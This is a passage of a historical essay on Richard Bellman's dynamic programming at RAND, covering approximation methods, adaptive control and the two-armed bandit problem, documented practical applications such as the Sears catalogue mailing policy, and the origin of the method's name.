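| 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.202 |
| −0.8 | 4.89 | 4.876 |
| −1.0 | 8.67 | 8.666 |

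Most of the differences are around 1% or less, but the polynomial is more than 5% too high at 0.2. The true penalty at zero is zero, because a controller who starts there has nothing to correct. The penalties are much higher on the negative side because u drifts faster there. It would go from −1 to −3 in a single step, whereas if it started at 1 it would stay there.

This test had only one state variable, for which a grid was already good enough. Bellman and Dreyfus said their method made problems with four or five variables feasible, but they did not solve one in the paper. The extra computing time could be considerable. With four variables, a polynomial of degree 5 and five special points for each variable, the machine must examine 625 states. If it tries 100 decisions in each, multiplying by the coefficients alone would take the JOHNNIAC over an hour per stage. With degree 10 and ten points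 for each variable, it would take almost six days per stage. A low-degree polynomial may also fit poorly where a constraint puts a sharp bend in the value function.

Others at RAND continued this work. Hastings (1959), in *Approximation techniques in dynamic programming*, studied the numerical solution of a functional equation in one variable. Bellman, Kalaba and Kotkin (1962), in *Polynomial approximation*, used Legendre polynomials in programs written in FORTRAN, an early programming language. Their results were for allocation problems in one and two dimensions, which an ordinary grid could still handle.

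### What a user could calculate in 1955

In the spring of 1955, a supply officer with access to the JOHNNIAC could have computed the best ordering policy for one kind of spare part in a few minutes, once someone had written and checked the program. Access was hard to get because RAND had built the machine for its own use. A policy for two parts with related demands would have taken hours and clever use of the drum. A policy for three such parts would have been infeasible without a coarser grid or some special feature, such as the proportional returns in the steel problem.

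Treating every part separately would have avoided the curse of dimensionality, but at two and a half minutes each, the Navy's three million items would still have taken the JOHNNIAC fourteen years to compute.

The calculations beyond the JOHNNIAC's reach were still computable in principle, and those with three variables later became feasible. A three-variable table of a million JOHNNIAC words takes up 5 megabytes, about as much as a large digital photograph. For ten variables with 100 points each, the table would have 10²⁰ entries, still far more than any computer can hold.

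## Learning while deciding: adaptive control, 1953 to 1961

All the tables so far depend on numbers that somebody supplied beforehand, such as the return on a dollar or the chance of losing a bomber. Bellman also studied *adaptive control processes*, in which the controller lacks some of these numbers and must learn how the system behaves while controlling it. This part of his work comes closest to a theory of an ideal learning agent. He and his RAND colleague Robert Kalaba described the subject to control engineers in *On Adaptive Control Processes* (1959). They thought devices that "learn" had impressive military and commercial implications, but that both their theory and construction were in their infancy.

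People adjusted their plans as they learned before there was a theory of how to do it. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, gives the example of P. C. Mahalanobis, a statistician who had to find out in 1938 how much land in Bengal was planted with jute. Mahalanobis first ran small surveys to estimate the quantities he needed to design the large one. Robbins credits Wald with the first significant theory, which included a general method of working backwards, but warns that its probability problems were formidable.

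By 1953, Bellman had worked on learning processes with Theodore Harris and Harold Shapiro. The models came from psychology. In a typical model, a subject turns left with probability x, and a fixed rule raises or lowers x after each result. A functional equation describes how the subject's habits develop, but there is no attempt to find the best way to learn. At the end of his 1953 address to the American Mathematical Society, Bellman called the mathematics of learning processes "very difficult" and simply referred his audience to papers on it.

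### A known machine and an unknown one

In 1956 Bellman published a paper in the Indian statistical journal *Sankhyā* about a player choosing between two slot machines. The player knows how often one machine pays but not how often the other does, and wants to win as much as possible. According to Jacko's *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), this was the first treatment of the problem in Bayesian decision theory, which represents the player's uncertainty by probabilities. Bellman assumed that play continues forever, with each payoff worth a fixed fraction less than the one before, and proposed solving the problem by working backwards.

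The biostatistician William Thompson had already posed a version of the problem in 1933, with medical treatments in mind. Allied analysts struggled with it during the Second World War, and the mathematician Peter Whittle later recalled a suggestion to drop it over Germany as "the ultimate instrument of intellectual sabotage".

Two plays are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose machine A pays 1 with a known probability of 0.55. Machine B also pays 1, but with an unknown probability, and the player considers every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. B's first play is worth 0.5 on average, so a player who looks only one play ahead will choose A. Playing A reveals nothing about B, so the player will choose A again, for an expected total of 1.10.

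If the player tries B first, the player uses Bayes' rule to revise beliefs about B, multiplying the weight on each possible probability by the chance of the observed result if that probability were the true one. For example, a payoff is twice as likely if B pays 80% of the time as if it pays 40% of the time, so after one payoff 80% has twice the weight of 40%. B's expected chance of paying, averaged over all the possibilities, rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In general, after m payoffs and n failures, it is (m + 1)/(m + n + 2).

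| Result of trying B | Chance of this result | B's expected chance of paying next time | Best second play | Value of second play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 1/2 | 0.667 | B | 0.667 |
| B does not pay | 1/2 | 0.333 | A | 0.550 |

The expected total is 0.5 plus the average of 0.667 and 0.55, or about 1.108. The player gives up 0.05 on the first play but gains an average of 0.058 on the second.

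The same reasoning works for any number of plays. Let V_N(m, n) be the best expected total with N plays left, when B has paid m times and failed n times, and let q be B's expected chance of paying. Then V_N(m, n) is the larger of

0.55 + V_{N−1}(m, n), for playing A, and

q[1 + V_{N−1}(m + 1, n)] + (1 − q)V_{N−1}(m, n + 1), for playing B.

As in the inspection of shells, the state describes what the decision maker believes. Trying B is worthwhile because it can lead to states in which the player expects to do better, so the equation needs no separate term for the value of learning.

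Learning about B is worth more when more plays are left in which to use the information. The following table shows how often A must pay for the two machines to be equally good first choices. If A pays less often than this, the player should try B first.

| Plays left | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even probability for A | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.591 | 0.616 |

The answer also depends on the player's initial beliefs. Suppose experience with similar machines has made the player as confident as if B had paid in nine of eighteen plays. B's expected chance of paying is still 0.5, but a payoff would raise it only to 0.524, not enough to make the player prefer B to A. With two plays left, trying B first would therefore be worth 1.05, less than the 1.10 from staying with A.

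### Beliefs as part of the state

Bellman and Kalaba set out the general method in February 1959, in *Dynamic Programming and Adaptive Processes*. They wrote of "the ironical position of making precise what we mean by ignorance", and distinguished three levels of knowledge. A controller may know exactly what each decision will do, know only the probabilities of its effects, or not know even those probabilities. Bellman and Kalaba noted that the hierarchy could continue, but they confined themselves to fixed but unknown probabilities.

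Their controller can observe the system's physical state and begins with a probability distribution for whatever is unknown. It acts as if this distribution were correct until it learns more, then revises it by a rule such as Bayes' rule. The state in the functional equation is the physical state together with the current distribution. Each decision leads to a new physical state and a new distribution, and the principle of optimality applies to the pair.

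The equation is hard to use because one part of the state is now a function, a probability distribution, and a table of values would need an entry for every possible distribution. With only ten hypotheses about how the system works, and the probability of each rounded to a whole percentage, there would still be about 4 trillion possible distributions. Bellman and Kalaba acknowledged that this effectively prevented a numerical solution.

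Their way around the difficulty was to look for problems in which a few numbers can summarize everything the controller has learned. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic. In their example, a quantity u changes at each step to

au + r + v,

where a is a known constant, v is the controller's correction, and r is a random disturbance. The disturbance is 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The order of past disturbances does not matter, so the controller needs to remember only the number of ones, m, and the number of zeros, n. The state has shrunk from a number and a function to three numbers.

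Let f_N(c, m, n) be the lowest expected penalty when u is at c and N steps remain, and let q be the expected chance that the next disturbance is 1. If each step carries a penalty of b times the square of the new value of u, then f_N(c, m, n) is the smallest value, over all permitted corrections v, of

q[b(ac + v + 1)² + f_{N−1}(ac + v + 1, m + 1, n)] + (1 − q)[b(ac + v)² + f_{N−1}(ac + v, m, n + 1)].

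Bellman and Kalaba also added a penalty for the size of the final error. Without that penalty, a controller that starts at zero with one step left should apply a correction of −q. If all probabilities are equally likely at first, the best correction is −0.5 before the controller has observed any disturbances and −0.67 if three of the last four disturbances were ones.

This example is easier than the slot machines in one important way, because the controller learns the same amount whatever it does. It can always work out the latest disturbance from the change in u, whereas the slot-machine player learns about B only by playing B. Rosenfeld (1962), in *Adaptive Decision Processes*, studied a more complicated problem of the slot-machine kind, a repeated game between two opponents in which some payoffs are unknown until a play produces them.

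The reduction to counts fits Klein's view that the limits of computation influenced RAND's mathematics, though Bellman and Kalaba considered the reduction as essential for mathematical analysis as for computation. With 100 grid points for u and ten steps, no table in their example would need more than 1,000 entries, so the calculation could have fitted in the JOHNNIAC's main memory.

But they reported no calculation in the February paper and wrote that computing solutions was "by no means routine". They referred readers to Bellman's 1956 paper and 1957 book for proofs that solutions exist and are unique, and for results on the structure of the best policies. They left the explicit solution of problems with linear equations and quadratic penalties to a forthcoming thesis by Marshall Freimer. The paper mainly contributed a formulation and a way to simplify it in favourable cases.

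In the paper for control engineers, they expected explicit formulas only occasionally and intended to use computers for most solutions. Their example was a system governed by the Van der Pol equation, a standard model of an oscillator. Kalaba (1959), in *Some aspects of adaptive control processes*, considered a version in which the controller has only partial information about its own objective.

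Bellman's book *Adaptive Control Processes* (1961) treats deterministic and random control as well as adaptive control, and its stated aim was to make all three "amenable to machine solution". Only two of its eighteen chapters are mainly about adaptive processes. The second of these works through deterministic, random and adaptive versions of an example, and ends with the slot-machine problem, by then known as the two-armed bandit problem.

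### The cost of another unknown machine

Bellman's problem of 1956 has only one unknown machine, which keeps the calculation small. Up to 100 plays of that machine can produce 5,151 combinations of payoffs and failures. The player needs no other information, because the player never gains by returning to the unknown machine after giving it up. The player learns nothing from the known machine, and each play on it leaves fewer plays in which to use any new information.

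With two unknown machines, the player has to keep four counts, the payoffs and failures of each.

| Unknown machines | Combinations of payoffs and failures in up to 100 plays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5,151 |
| 2 | 4,598,126 |
| 3 | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 47 trillion |

The curse of dimensionality arises here too, but the extra dimensions come from the player not knowing how often each machine pays. A player who knew these rates would have nothing to calculate.

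The JOHNNIAC would have needed to store only the old and new tables at any one time, rather than all 4.6 million values. The largest pair would still have contained 338,350 numbers, about 21 times what its main memory and drum could hold together. Using main memory alone, it could have handled about 22 plays. Time was less of a problem, since the arithmetic would have taken less than four hours on the earlier estimates.

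The earliest computed solution Jacko lists is close to that. Steck (1964), in *A dynamic programming strategy for the two machine problem*, used a UNIVAC 1105 with 54 kilobytes of memory to find the best choices for the first 25 plays. The method assumed that after these 25 plays the player would stay with whichever machine looked better. This was a substantial simplification, because each payoff was worth 5% less than the one before, which left the later plays with 28% of the total weight.

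By 1978 the statistician Donald Berry had solved the problem for 100 plays. A modern computer can store all 4,598,126 values in about 37 megabytes, and Jacko's program solved a problem with 120 plays in about a twentieth of a second. A computer with 32 gigabytes of memory can keep the best choice for every combination in up to 1,440 plays. If the user wants only the first choice, it can handle 4,440 plays, though a problem of about that size takes days. Jacko points out that researchers kept calling problems with more than about 100 plays impractical long after computers could solve them. Even so, doubling the number of plays multiplies the work by about sixteen.

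Bellman had no general way to handle this growth. In a RAND memorandum from about 1963, *Dynamic Programming, Learning, and Adaptive Processes*, he wrote that the numerical methods failed when the state contained about ten numbers, or any functions. Approximations helped in some cases, but "we have not really come to grips with complexity". He added that nobody knew how the human mind made decisions from huge amounts of conflicting information.

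In 1974 John Gittins and D. M. Jones found a partial solution. They considered a process that goes on forever with discounted payoffs, as in Bellman's original problem, but allowed any number of unknown machines. The player calculates an index for each machine and always plays the machine with the highest index. The index is the break-even probability from the example with machines A and B, calculated for an endless process instead of a few plays. If each payoff is worth 10% less than the one before, the index of an untried machine is about 0.70.

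The player can calculate each machine's index without considering the other machines, as with the ratios for the gold mines. Ten unknown machines therefore require ten small calculations instead of one combined table, which would have about 3 × 10²² entries for 100 plays. But the rule is exact only if play never ends, the discount is constant, and playing one machine reveals nothing about the others. For a fixed number of plays it is an approximation, and finding the indices still requires dynamic programming.

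Tesfatsion (1978), in *A New Approach to Filtering and Adaptive Control*, proposed estimating the value of decisions directly and revising those estimates as results came in, instead of keeping track of probability distributions. This avoided the storage and calculation that Bayes' rule often requires, but the paper showed convergence only for a simple class of problems similar to the two-armed bandit.

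All the slot machine problems here are computable. With a fixed number of plays and uniform starting beliefs, solving them requires only a finite table of exact fractions. A program can also approximate the value of an endless discounted process to any accuracy by ignoring sufficiently distant payoffs. If each payoff is worth 5% less than the one before, all payoffs after the first 200 plays together have less than 0.004% of the total weight. Adding machines, plays or hypotheses can make the calculation infeasible, but it remains computable as long as their numbers are finite. AIXI, by contrast, is incomputable because it plans over beliefs about all computable environments.

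## Who used the answers, from the 1950s to now

Researchers can compute an optimal policy that nobody follows, so this section separates three kinds of evidence. Some researchers only proposed dynamic programming for a practical problem. Others computed an answer from an organization's own data. The cases that matter most are those in which an organization implemented the answer, meaning that it changed its decisions as a result.

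### Water at Grand Coulee

In early 1954 John Little, a doctoral student in physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), took up Massé's problem of when to release water from a reservoir and when to save it. His supervisor was Philip Morse, who had led American military operations research during the war. Little wrote his program for Whirlwind, a Navy-funded computer at MIT. A progress report from Project Whirlwind (1954) explains that the best release depends on the amount of water stored, the probabilities of future river flows, the expected demand for power and the cost of power from other sources.

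Whirlwind had already been used on a similar problem. In *The Optimum Use of Water Storage In Hydro Thermal Electric Systems*, Cypser (1953) started with a proposed plan and improved it step by step, using specific predictions of river flow and demand. Little instead planned to estimate how likely each future flow was from past flows of the Columbia River at the Grand Coulee Dam, in Washington State. This would produce a policy for whatever flow occurred, rather than a plan for one forecast.

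Whirlwind could do about 20,000 multiplications a second, ten times as many as the JOHNNIAC, but its main memory held only 2,048 numbers of about five digits each. Little made his final runs in the last months of 1954, according to MIT's *Project Whirlwind Summary Report No. 40* (1954). MIT's *Machine Methods of Computation and Numerical Analysis Quarterly Progress Report No. 15* (1955) confirms that he solved "a dynamic programming problem" on the machine that fall. His 1955 article, *The Use of Storage Water in a Hydroelectric System*, gives numerical results for what he calls a simple case.

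Little's thesis used real data, but there is no sign that anyone implemented its results. In a memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering, Graves and Larson write that Little tested his findings on data from the Columbia River, but they do not mention any dam operator using them. INFORMS's *Brief Biography* calls the thesis "likely the first non-military application of dynamic programming". That is true only of work that used Bellman's name for the method, since Massé had published a non-military application about ten years earlier.

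John Little later worked on advertising budgets for companies such as Nabisco, and came to think that researchers should build models that managers would use. He required a model to be, among other things, simple, easy to control and easy to communicate with.

### A rule for a desk calculator

At the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh, Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani, John Muth and Herbert Simon started from what a manager could calculate. Using military research money and data from a glass company, they looked for a rule to set a factory's production, workforce and stock each month. Klein reports that a middle manager had to be able to work out the rule in a few hours on a desk calculator, and someone with no mathematical training then had to be able to update the figures in five minutes a month.

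A dynamic programming table with stock, workforce and expected demand all in the state would have been too big for the computers of the time. The Carnegie group avoided the table by assuming quadratic costs, so that being twice as far from the ideal costs four times as much.

Suppose a factory must set its production before it knows whether demand will be 80 or 120 crates, which are equally likely. If the cost is the square of the difference between production and demand, the best production is 100 crates, the average demand. Any other distribution of demand with the same average would give the same answer, which simplifies the problem. But if each missing crate costs 9 and each surplus crate costs 1, the average demand is not enough to find the best decision. The factory should then produce 120 crates, at an average cost of 20, compared with an average cost of 100 for producing 100 crates.

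Simon proved a general version of this result, the certainty equivalence theorem. When costs are quadratic, the planner can replace each uncertain quantity with its expected value and solve the problem as if nothing were uncertain.

Quadratic costs also lead to simple rules, because their slopes are straight lines. Suppose the factory pays the square of any change in production from last month, plus the square of any gap between its stock at the end of the month and a target. If it looks only one month ahead, the best choice is

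production = (last month's production + expected demand + target stock − present stock) / 2.

If the factory made 100 crates last month, expects to sell 120, has 40 in stock and wants 50, it should make 115. Planning further ahead adds forecasts for later months and changes the weights, but a clerk still only has to multiply and add.

The disadvantage is that a quadratic cost penalizes falling 20 crates short of the target as much as exceeding it by 20. That may suit a factory but would not suit an air base short of engine parts.

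Simon and Muth both used theory to justify calculations that people could already do. Klein describes how Simon started with a convenient method of calculation and worked backwards to the kind of cost that would make it optimal, which was quadratic. The group's forecasts moved part of the way towards each new sales figure, so a forecast of 100 followed by sales of 120 might rise to 104. This had started as a rule of thumb, and Muth worked out what pattern of demand would make it the best possible forecast.

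The Carnegie researchers also had closer ties to their users than Bellman had to bomber crews. William Cooper, who directed some of the school's military-funded research, recalled that every team included someone from the company who was responsible for improving the operation under study. The production rules used real data and were designed from the start for monthly use. Klein describes their benefits conditionally, saying they would smooth production and lower costs if a company followed them.

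### The Sears catalogues

The clearest early case of implementation remained secret for about twenty years. Ronald Howard worked with the consulting firm Arthur D. Little on deciding which customers of the retailer Sears, Roebuck should receive its catalogues. *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (Howard, 2002) reprints his 1978 account.

The model had about 50 states, and customers could move between them each season. The return was the profit from a customer's purchases minus the cost of the catalogues. To estimate the chances of each move, the researchers made special runs of the company's Addressograph system, which used plates to print customers' addresses. Howard writes that the approach was feasible only because this system existed.

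The following made-up example has only two states. An order brings a profit of $10 and a catalogue costs $1.

| Customer | Chance of an order with catalogue | Chance without | Profit this season with catalogue | Profit without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered last season | 40% | 20% | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| Did not order last season | 12% | 4% | $0.20 | $0.40 |

A company that considers only the present season will mail catalogues only to recent customers. In the long run, one customer in sixteen will then be recent, and the company will earn about 56 cents per customer each season. If it mails to everyone, it loses 20 cents a season on each lapsed customer but wins more of them back. In the long run, one customer in six will then be recent, and average profit rises to about 67 cents.

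The optimal policy at Sears also gave up some immediate profit for later orders, and it differed from the company's existing policy. The researchers found it on a vacuum-tube computer by value iteration, which is Bellman's successive approximation of the value function. They predicted that it would raise the catalogues' profits by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. They tested the policy on a group of customers whose purchases Sears monitored closely. Sears then applied it to all its customers, and Howard reports that the results closely matched the predictions.

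This account relies on Howard's own recollection. When asked how to obtain the study, he said the data were probably buried in the two companies' archives. But he was directly involved, and he describes a test followed by full implementation, which is much more than anyone has reported for the gold-mining rule or Little's reservoirs.

The Sears work also influenced the theory. The long computer runs made Howard suspect that he could find the best policy without value iteration, and after about six months he had developed policy iteration. He had not known of Bellman's similar idea, though he thought his supervisor might have. Because Sears's information was confidential, Howard's 1960 book explained the method with artificial examples, and its readers could not have known that the method came from work on a retailer's mailing list.

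In 1978 Howard knew of only one other significant application of Markov decision processes, which concerned metals futures and was also confidential. He thought the people with suitable problems did not know the models well enough to use them, while those who knew the models seldom met practical problems. Journals had little to print because companies kept their best ideas secret and gave their analysts no reason to publish. In 2002 he was more optimistic because shops and websites now recorded purchases automatically, so a database could instantly supply the probabilities that had once taken much work to extract.

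Better data did not change the mail-order business quickly. *Dynamic Catalog Mailing Policies*, published in 2006, describes the industry's practice as "invariably myopic". Firms still sent catalogues to the customers most likely to order from them and ignored the effect on later orders. Sears's competitors had not learned to use a policy like its own.

### Looking for users

The operations researcher D. J. White published surveys of applications of Markov decision processes in 1985, 1988 and 1993. For the first, White looked for cases where the results had been implemented or had at least influenced a decision. Few organizations had implemented them, though researchers were modelling a growing number of practical problems as Markov decision processes.

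The economist John Rust came to a similar conclusion about dynamic programming as a whole in *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (2018). He calls the motivation for developing it "eminently practical" and credits the method with transforming economics, engineering and operations research as academic subjects, but he had trouble finding firms or individuals whose decisions it had improved.

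Rust did not make a systematic survey, and secrecy limits how many uses anyone could count. Amazon's chief economist told him he could not discuss the company's methods. A similar search in 1970 would have missed Sears. But secrecy does not explain every case where Rust found no use, because the chief risk officer of the investment company BlackRock said he knew of no dynamic programming in his part of the firm.

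It can also be hard to tell from the outside whether a firm uses the method. Airlines and hotels buy software that adjusts prices as seats and rooms fill up, and the industry that supplies it has sales of more than $10 billion a year. Dynamic programming suits the airlines' problem, with the unsold seats and the days until departure as the state. One study found that an airline's prices on routes without competitors closely matched a dynamic programming solution. But Rust points out that good rules of thumb could produce the same prices, and he could not confirm that any of the software companies used dynamic programming.

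The table shows how far some of his better-documented cases had got by 2018.

| Problem | How far it got | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for contact-lens sales agents | Implemented from January 2009 | Revenue up 9%, or about $12 million a year |
| Norfolk Southern's locomotives | Implemented for several years | No published estimate of extra profit |
| Replacing Korean rental cars | Field test at four locations | Rental revenue 12% higher than at six other locations |
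| Replacing rented construction machines | Computed with real data | Predicted profit 10% to 25% higher |
| Buying and pricing steel | Computed with real data | Profit 12% to 29% higher in simulations |

The contact-lens company paid its 87 sales agents a commission on sales between a quarterly quota and a ceiling. An agent who was far from the quota, or had already reached the ceiling, had little reason to make another sale. Misra and Nair used dynamic programming to model how agents spread their effort over the quarter and to look for a pay scheme that would earn the company more. Their model allowed for a separate scheme for each agent, but the company feared that this would damage morale and adopted a single scheme without quotas or ceilings. The 9% figure compares revenue before and after the change, so other causes could have contributed, though Rust notes that the new scheme began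 during a deep recession.

The railway Norfolk Southern replaced a simple statistical forecast with approximate dynamic programming to decide how many locomotives it needed. It had over 2,000, and a new one cost more than $2 million, so a 5% error in fleet size would have been worth over $200 million. Correcting the data and matching the model to past operations took years. The system helped the railway reduce its fleet in the recession and expand it again in 2010.

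The Korean company replaced its rental cars after about 2.7 years. Rust and Cho calculated that it should keep them roughly twice as long and charge less for the older ones. Managers worried that customers would switch from new cars to cheap old ones, so the company tried the idea at four rural locations, discounting cars more than two years old by 20%. Few customers switched, and revenue rose. Rust nevertheless lists this as a potential application, because the company had not adopted the policy in its normal operations.

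Outside business, the economist David Romer found that American football teams kicked the ball away on fourth down much more often than they should. Rust reports some evidence that teams have since changed their play. The financial planning software MaxiFi also uses a form of dynamic programming and has over 100,000 customers, but its founder did not know how many of them followed its advice.

### Nine thousand small problems

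The steel firm bought about 9,000 products in bulk and resold them in smaller quantities. To make the problem small enough to solve, Rust and his co-author Hall modeled each product separately, with two main state variables, the stock and the wholesale price. A single model of the whole firm would have had about 18,000 dimensions. With 100 grid points for each, its table would have needed 10^36,000 entries.

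Hall and Rust treated each product as a separate small firm. On the same grid, that requires 9,000 tables of 10,000 entries each, or 90 million entries, which an ordinary computer can easily hold. The split is exact if the products do not compete for warehouse space or for money to buy stock, and Hall and Rust judged that this was nearly true for this firm.

The solution for each product is an (s,S) rule, like the one Arrow and colleagues studied for the Navy, except that the two levels depend on the wholesale price. When steel is unusually cheap, the firm should reorder sooner and buy more, because the price is likely to rise. Simulations for 1997 to 2004 suggested that following the rule would have increased profits by 12% to 29%, even if the firm had added a fixed markup to the wholesale price.

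The same calculation gives a better basis for setting selling prices. The firm's computer system showed its sales staff what each piece of steel had originally cost, but they needed the value of having one more unit in stock, which Massé had calculated for water. That value can be below the wholesale price when the warehouse is overstocked and well above it when stock is low. The firm had not adopted the method by 2018, although it acknowledged that it was probably losing significant profits without this information.

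Rust considers this kind of decomposition the most promising path to practical use. Satellite navigation, for example, can find the fastest route to a destination without solving the harder problem of where the driver should go.

### Why so few

Rust considers three explanations for the shortage of confirmed cases. The first is that people and firms already make nearly optimal decisions through experience, so they do not need the calculation. He rejects this because of extensive evidence to the contrary, including the firms in his own studies that could have earned more. The other two, which he thinks are important, are that people do not know the method or cannot apply it, and that real problems are too complicated to formulate and solve.

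Part of the complication is the curse of dimensionality, which affects how much work a problem takes rather than whether it can be computed at all. In 1989 Chow and Tsitsiklis proved that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case when states and decisions both vary continuously. The minimum work can then grow in proportion to (1/ε)^d, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error multiplies the work by 1,024. In 1997 Rust proved that a method using random sampling avoids this growth when there are finitely many decisions to choose from.

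But Rust gave most weight to the difficulty of defining the problem. Managers may disagree about what a company is trying to maximize, and they may not know how customers and competitors will respond. Chess has fixed rules and a clear result, so a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself. To practise this way, a firm would first need a realistic simulation of its market, and building one requires knowledge it lacks. Rust therefore doubted that reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error, would soon do as well in business as it had in board games.

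The successful cases fit this explanation. Sears and Norfolk Southern had narrow problems, detailed records and costs they could measure in dollars, and they made the same kind of decision repeatedly. Few of the difficult decisions that generals and chief executives face have these features.

Rust expected the use of dynamic programming to grow rapidly as computers became more powerful and companies collected more data. His count stops in 2018, before much of the recent progress in AI, so it doesn't establish how widely organizations use the method in 2026.

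## What Bellman and later historians said the work was

The shortage of confirmed users doesn't show what Bellman was trying to do, because he could have sought practical results without achieving them. He explained his intentions many times, but his best-known explanations come from his autobiography, *Eye of the Hurricane*, published in 1984, the year he died and more than thirty years after the events he was describing. In a passage that Dreyfus excerpts, Bellman himself complains that hindsight makes discoveries look logical, and warns that "none of these analyses must be taken too seriously". Where the autobiography and his writings of the 1950s differ, the earlier writings are the better guide.

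### The story of the name

Bellman recalls that he spent the fall of 1950 at RAND, where his first task was to find a name for multistage decision processes. According to him, Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson had "a pathological fear and hatred of the word, research", and the Air Force, which paid for RAND's work, answered to Wilson. Bellman wanted to shield them both "from the fact that I was really doing mathematics". He settled on "dynamic programming", which he called "something not even a Congressman could object to". He chose "programming" over "planning", and added "dynamic" because it had a precise meaning in physics and he could not think of a way to use it as an insult.

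The dates do not fit, because Wilson became Secretary of Defense in January 1953. In the fall of 1950 George Marshall held the post, and Wilson was running General Motors. Klein reports that John von Neumann submitted Bellman's first public paper on the subject to the National Academy of Sciences in June 1952. The paper came out that year as *On the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, so Bellman had the name at least seven months before Wilson took office.

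Even 1950 may be too early a date for the name "dynamic programming". Klein repeats Bellman's date, but she also says that a RAND memorandum he wrote in 1951 set out the method before it had a name. Its title refers to "sequential analysis", Wald's term. If Klein is right about the memorandum, Bellman chose the name between 1951 and June 1952.

Bellman also told the story in other ways. Harold Kushner, who had the office next to Bellman's at RAND in the summer of 1965, described two of them in a 2004 acceptance speech, published on the American Automatic Control Council's page *Richard E. Bellman Control Heritage Award*. In one version Kushner had heard, the enemy of mathematics was an assistant secretary of the Air Force who was about to visit RAND. This version avoids the problem with Wilson's dates, but it is hard to check because it doesn't name the official or give a year. When Kushner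 asked him directly, Bellman said he had wanted to upstage George Dantzig's linear programming by replacing "linear" with "dynamic". Kushner thought both motives might be real.

The rivalry with Dantzig fits the history of the word "programming". Klein explains that the armed forces used the word for drawing up plans and schedules long before it meant writing computer code. The Pentagon had hired Dantzig in 1946 to mechanize that planning. An officer who read "dynamic programming" would therefore have expected a method of planning.

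Bellman's caution about the word "research" is believable too. In April 1947 Arthur Raymond, a vice president of Douglas Aircraft, told the Army Air Forces that RAND had a planning contract, not a research contract, although its name stood for "research and development". Bellman's dislike of the word "planning" may have had a different cause. Klein points out that Americans strongly associated government planning with fascism and communism.

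Bellman used the word "theory" in the titles of his 1952 outline, his 1953 report and his address to the American Mathematical Society, which did little to hide a theory if that was his aim. RAND issued the 1953 report in Wilson's first year in office and openly described its subject as a mathematical theory.

In a 2006 speech on the same page, the control theorist Tamer Başar said that fundamental research had prospered at RAND, "perhaps somewhat camouflaged initially". But Başar, Klein and Dreyfus all took the Wilson story from the autobiography, so their versions do not corroborate it. The story is poor evidence of why Bellman chose the name, though it suggests that he later thought of his work at RAND as mathematics.

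### Leaving number theory

Since he was sixteen, Bellman had wanted to work on analytic number theory, which uses the methods of calculus to study whole numbers. He could do this at Stanford, where he had tenure, or take a permanent job at RAND. He recalls that he could have stayed at Stanford for another thirty-eight years, until he retired at seventy. He was born in 1920, so this puts the decision in about 1952, the year Klein gives. INFORMS also dates RAND's full-time offer to 1952, although another INFORMS page, *Richard Bellman at RAND*, gives 1953 as the year he joined.

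In the autobiography, Bellman presents this as a choice between being "a traditional intellectual" and being a modern one who used his research on "the problems of contemporary society". He had other reasons besides this apparent preference for practice. He admits that he could not do the number theory he wanted, perhaps because mathematics was not ready for it and certainly because he did not know enough. He also liked Los Angeles. He says dynamic programming first attracted him because "there was a good deal of good analysis there", and only then adds that he could see many applications.

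He also expected RAND to give him time. Yu (2024) quotes him in *Eye of the Hurricane*, a collection of extracts from the autobiography, as looking forward to a job with no teaching, committee work or contract proposals. Bellman knew he could do too much research and too little application, or the reverse, but he was confident he could strike a balance.

Kushner gives a similar account of Bellman's first summer at RAND, in 1948. Bellman went there to work with talented colleagues on mathematics that already interested him, and the excitement around operations research gradually drew him in.

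Mathematicians at the time looked down on applied work. Dreyfus, who worked with Bellman at RAND, remembers that when mathematics departments invited Bellman to speak, he enjoyed telling them that he preferred applied work because the real world was more challenging and made greater mathematical demands.

### Policies, equations and numbers

Bellman's statements about the work itself are easiest to compare in the order in which he wrote them.

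| Written | Period described | What Bellman wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | The present | His equations are useful "both theoretically and computationally" |
| August 1953 | The present | The theory stands or falls on whether it can produce numbers |
| 1954 | The present | The theory was created for "the mathematical problems" of multistage decisions |
| 1957 | The present | The structure of policies is more interesting than numerical solutions |
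| 1984 | Up to about 1954 | He had learned to scorn numerical work and took it up "quite diffidently" |

His emphasis depended partly on his audience. In his address to the American Mathematical Society, Bellman briefly considered the problem as a "practical man" before "donning our mathematical cap again". He told the mathematicians that his equations were "wholly different from any encountered previously in analysis". The published footnote dates this talk to September 1953, but 1954 is more likely because the journal received the text on 27 August 1954 and Bellman's RAND typescript gives the day of the talk as 2 September.

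In *Some Applications of the Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) explained the same theory to operations researchers through one problem involving chance and one without it. He stressed that new problems always require ingenuity, which no amount of "axiomatics and rigid prescriptions" could replace.

The 1957 remark comes from *Dynamic Programming and the Numerical Solution of Variational Problems*, an *Operations Research* article that Klein quotes. Bellman wrote that he was, in the main, "more interested in the structure of policies" than in numerical solutions. But ten pages earlier he had said the article aimed to present a simple technique that anyone who knew elementary calculus could use to compute solutions "in a routine fashion".

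Bellman wanted both because people usually need to know how the answer changes with the starting amount and the length of time. He thought that if a series of increasingly complicated approximations all had the same structure, the mathematics had produced something of value.

Knowing the structure can also help a practical user. If the cart has no speed limit, a driver using bang-bang control doesn't need a table, because the switch from engine to brakes always comes halfway to the mark. Once Scarf had proved that an (s,S) rule was best, a storekeeper had only two numbers to find. So although the 1957 remark shows that Bellman wanted more from a calculation than its answer, it doesn't show that he had lost interest in applications.

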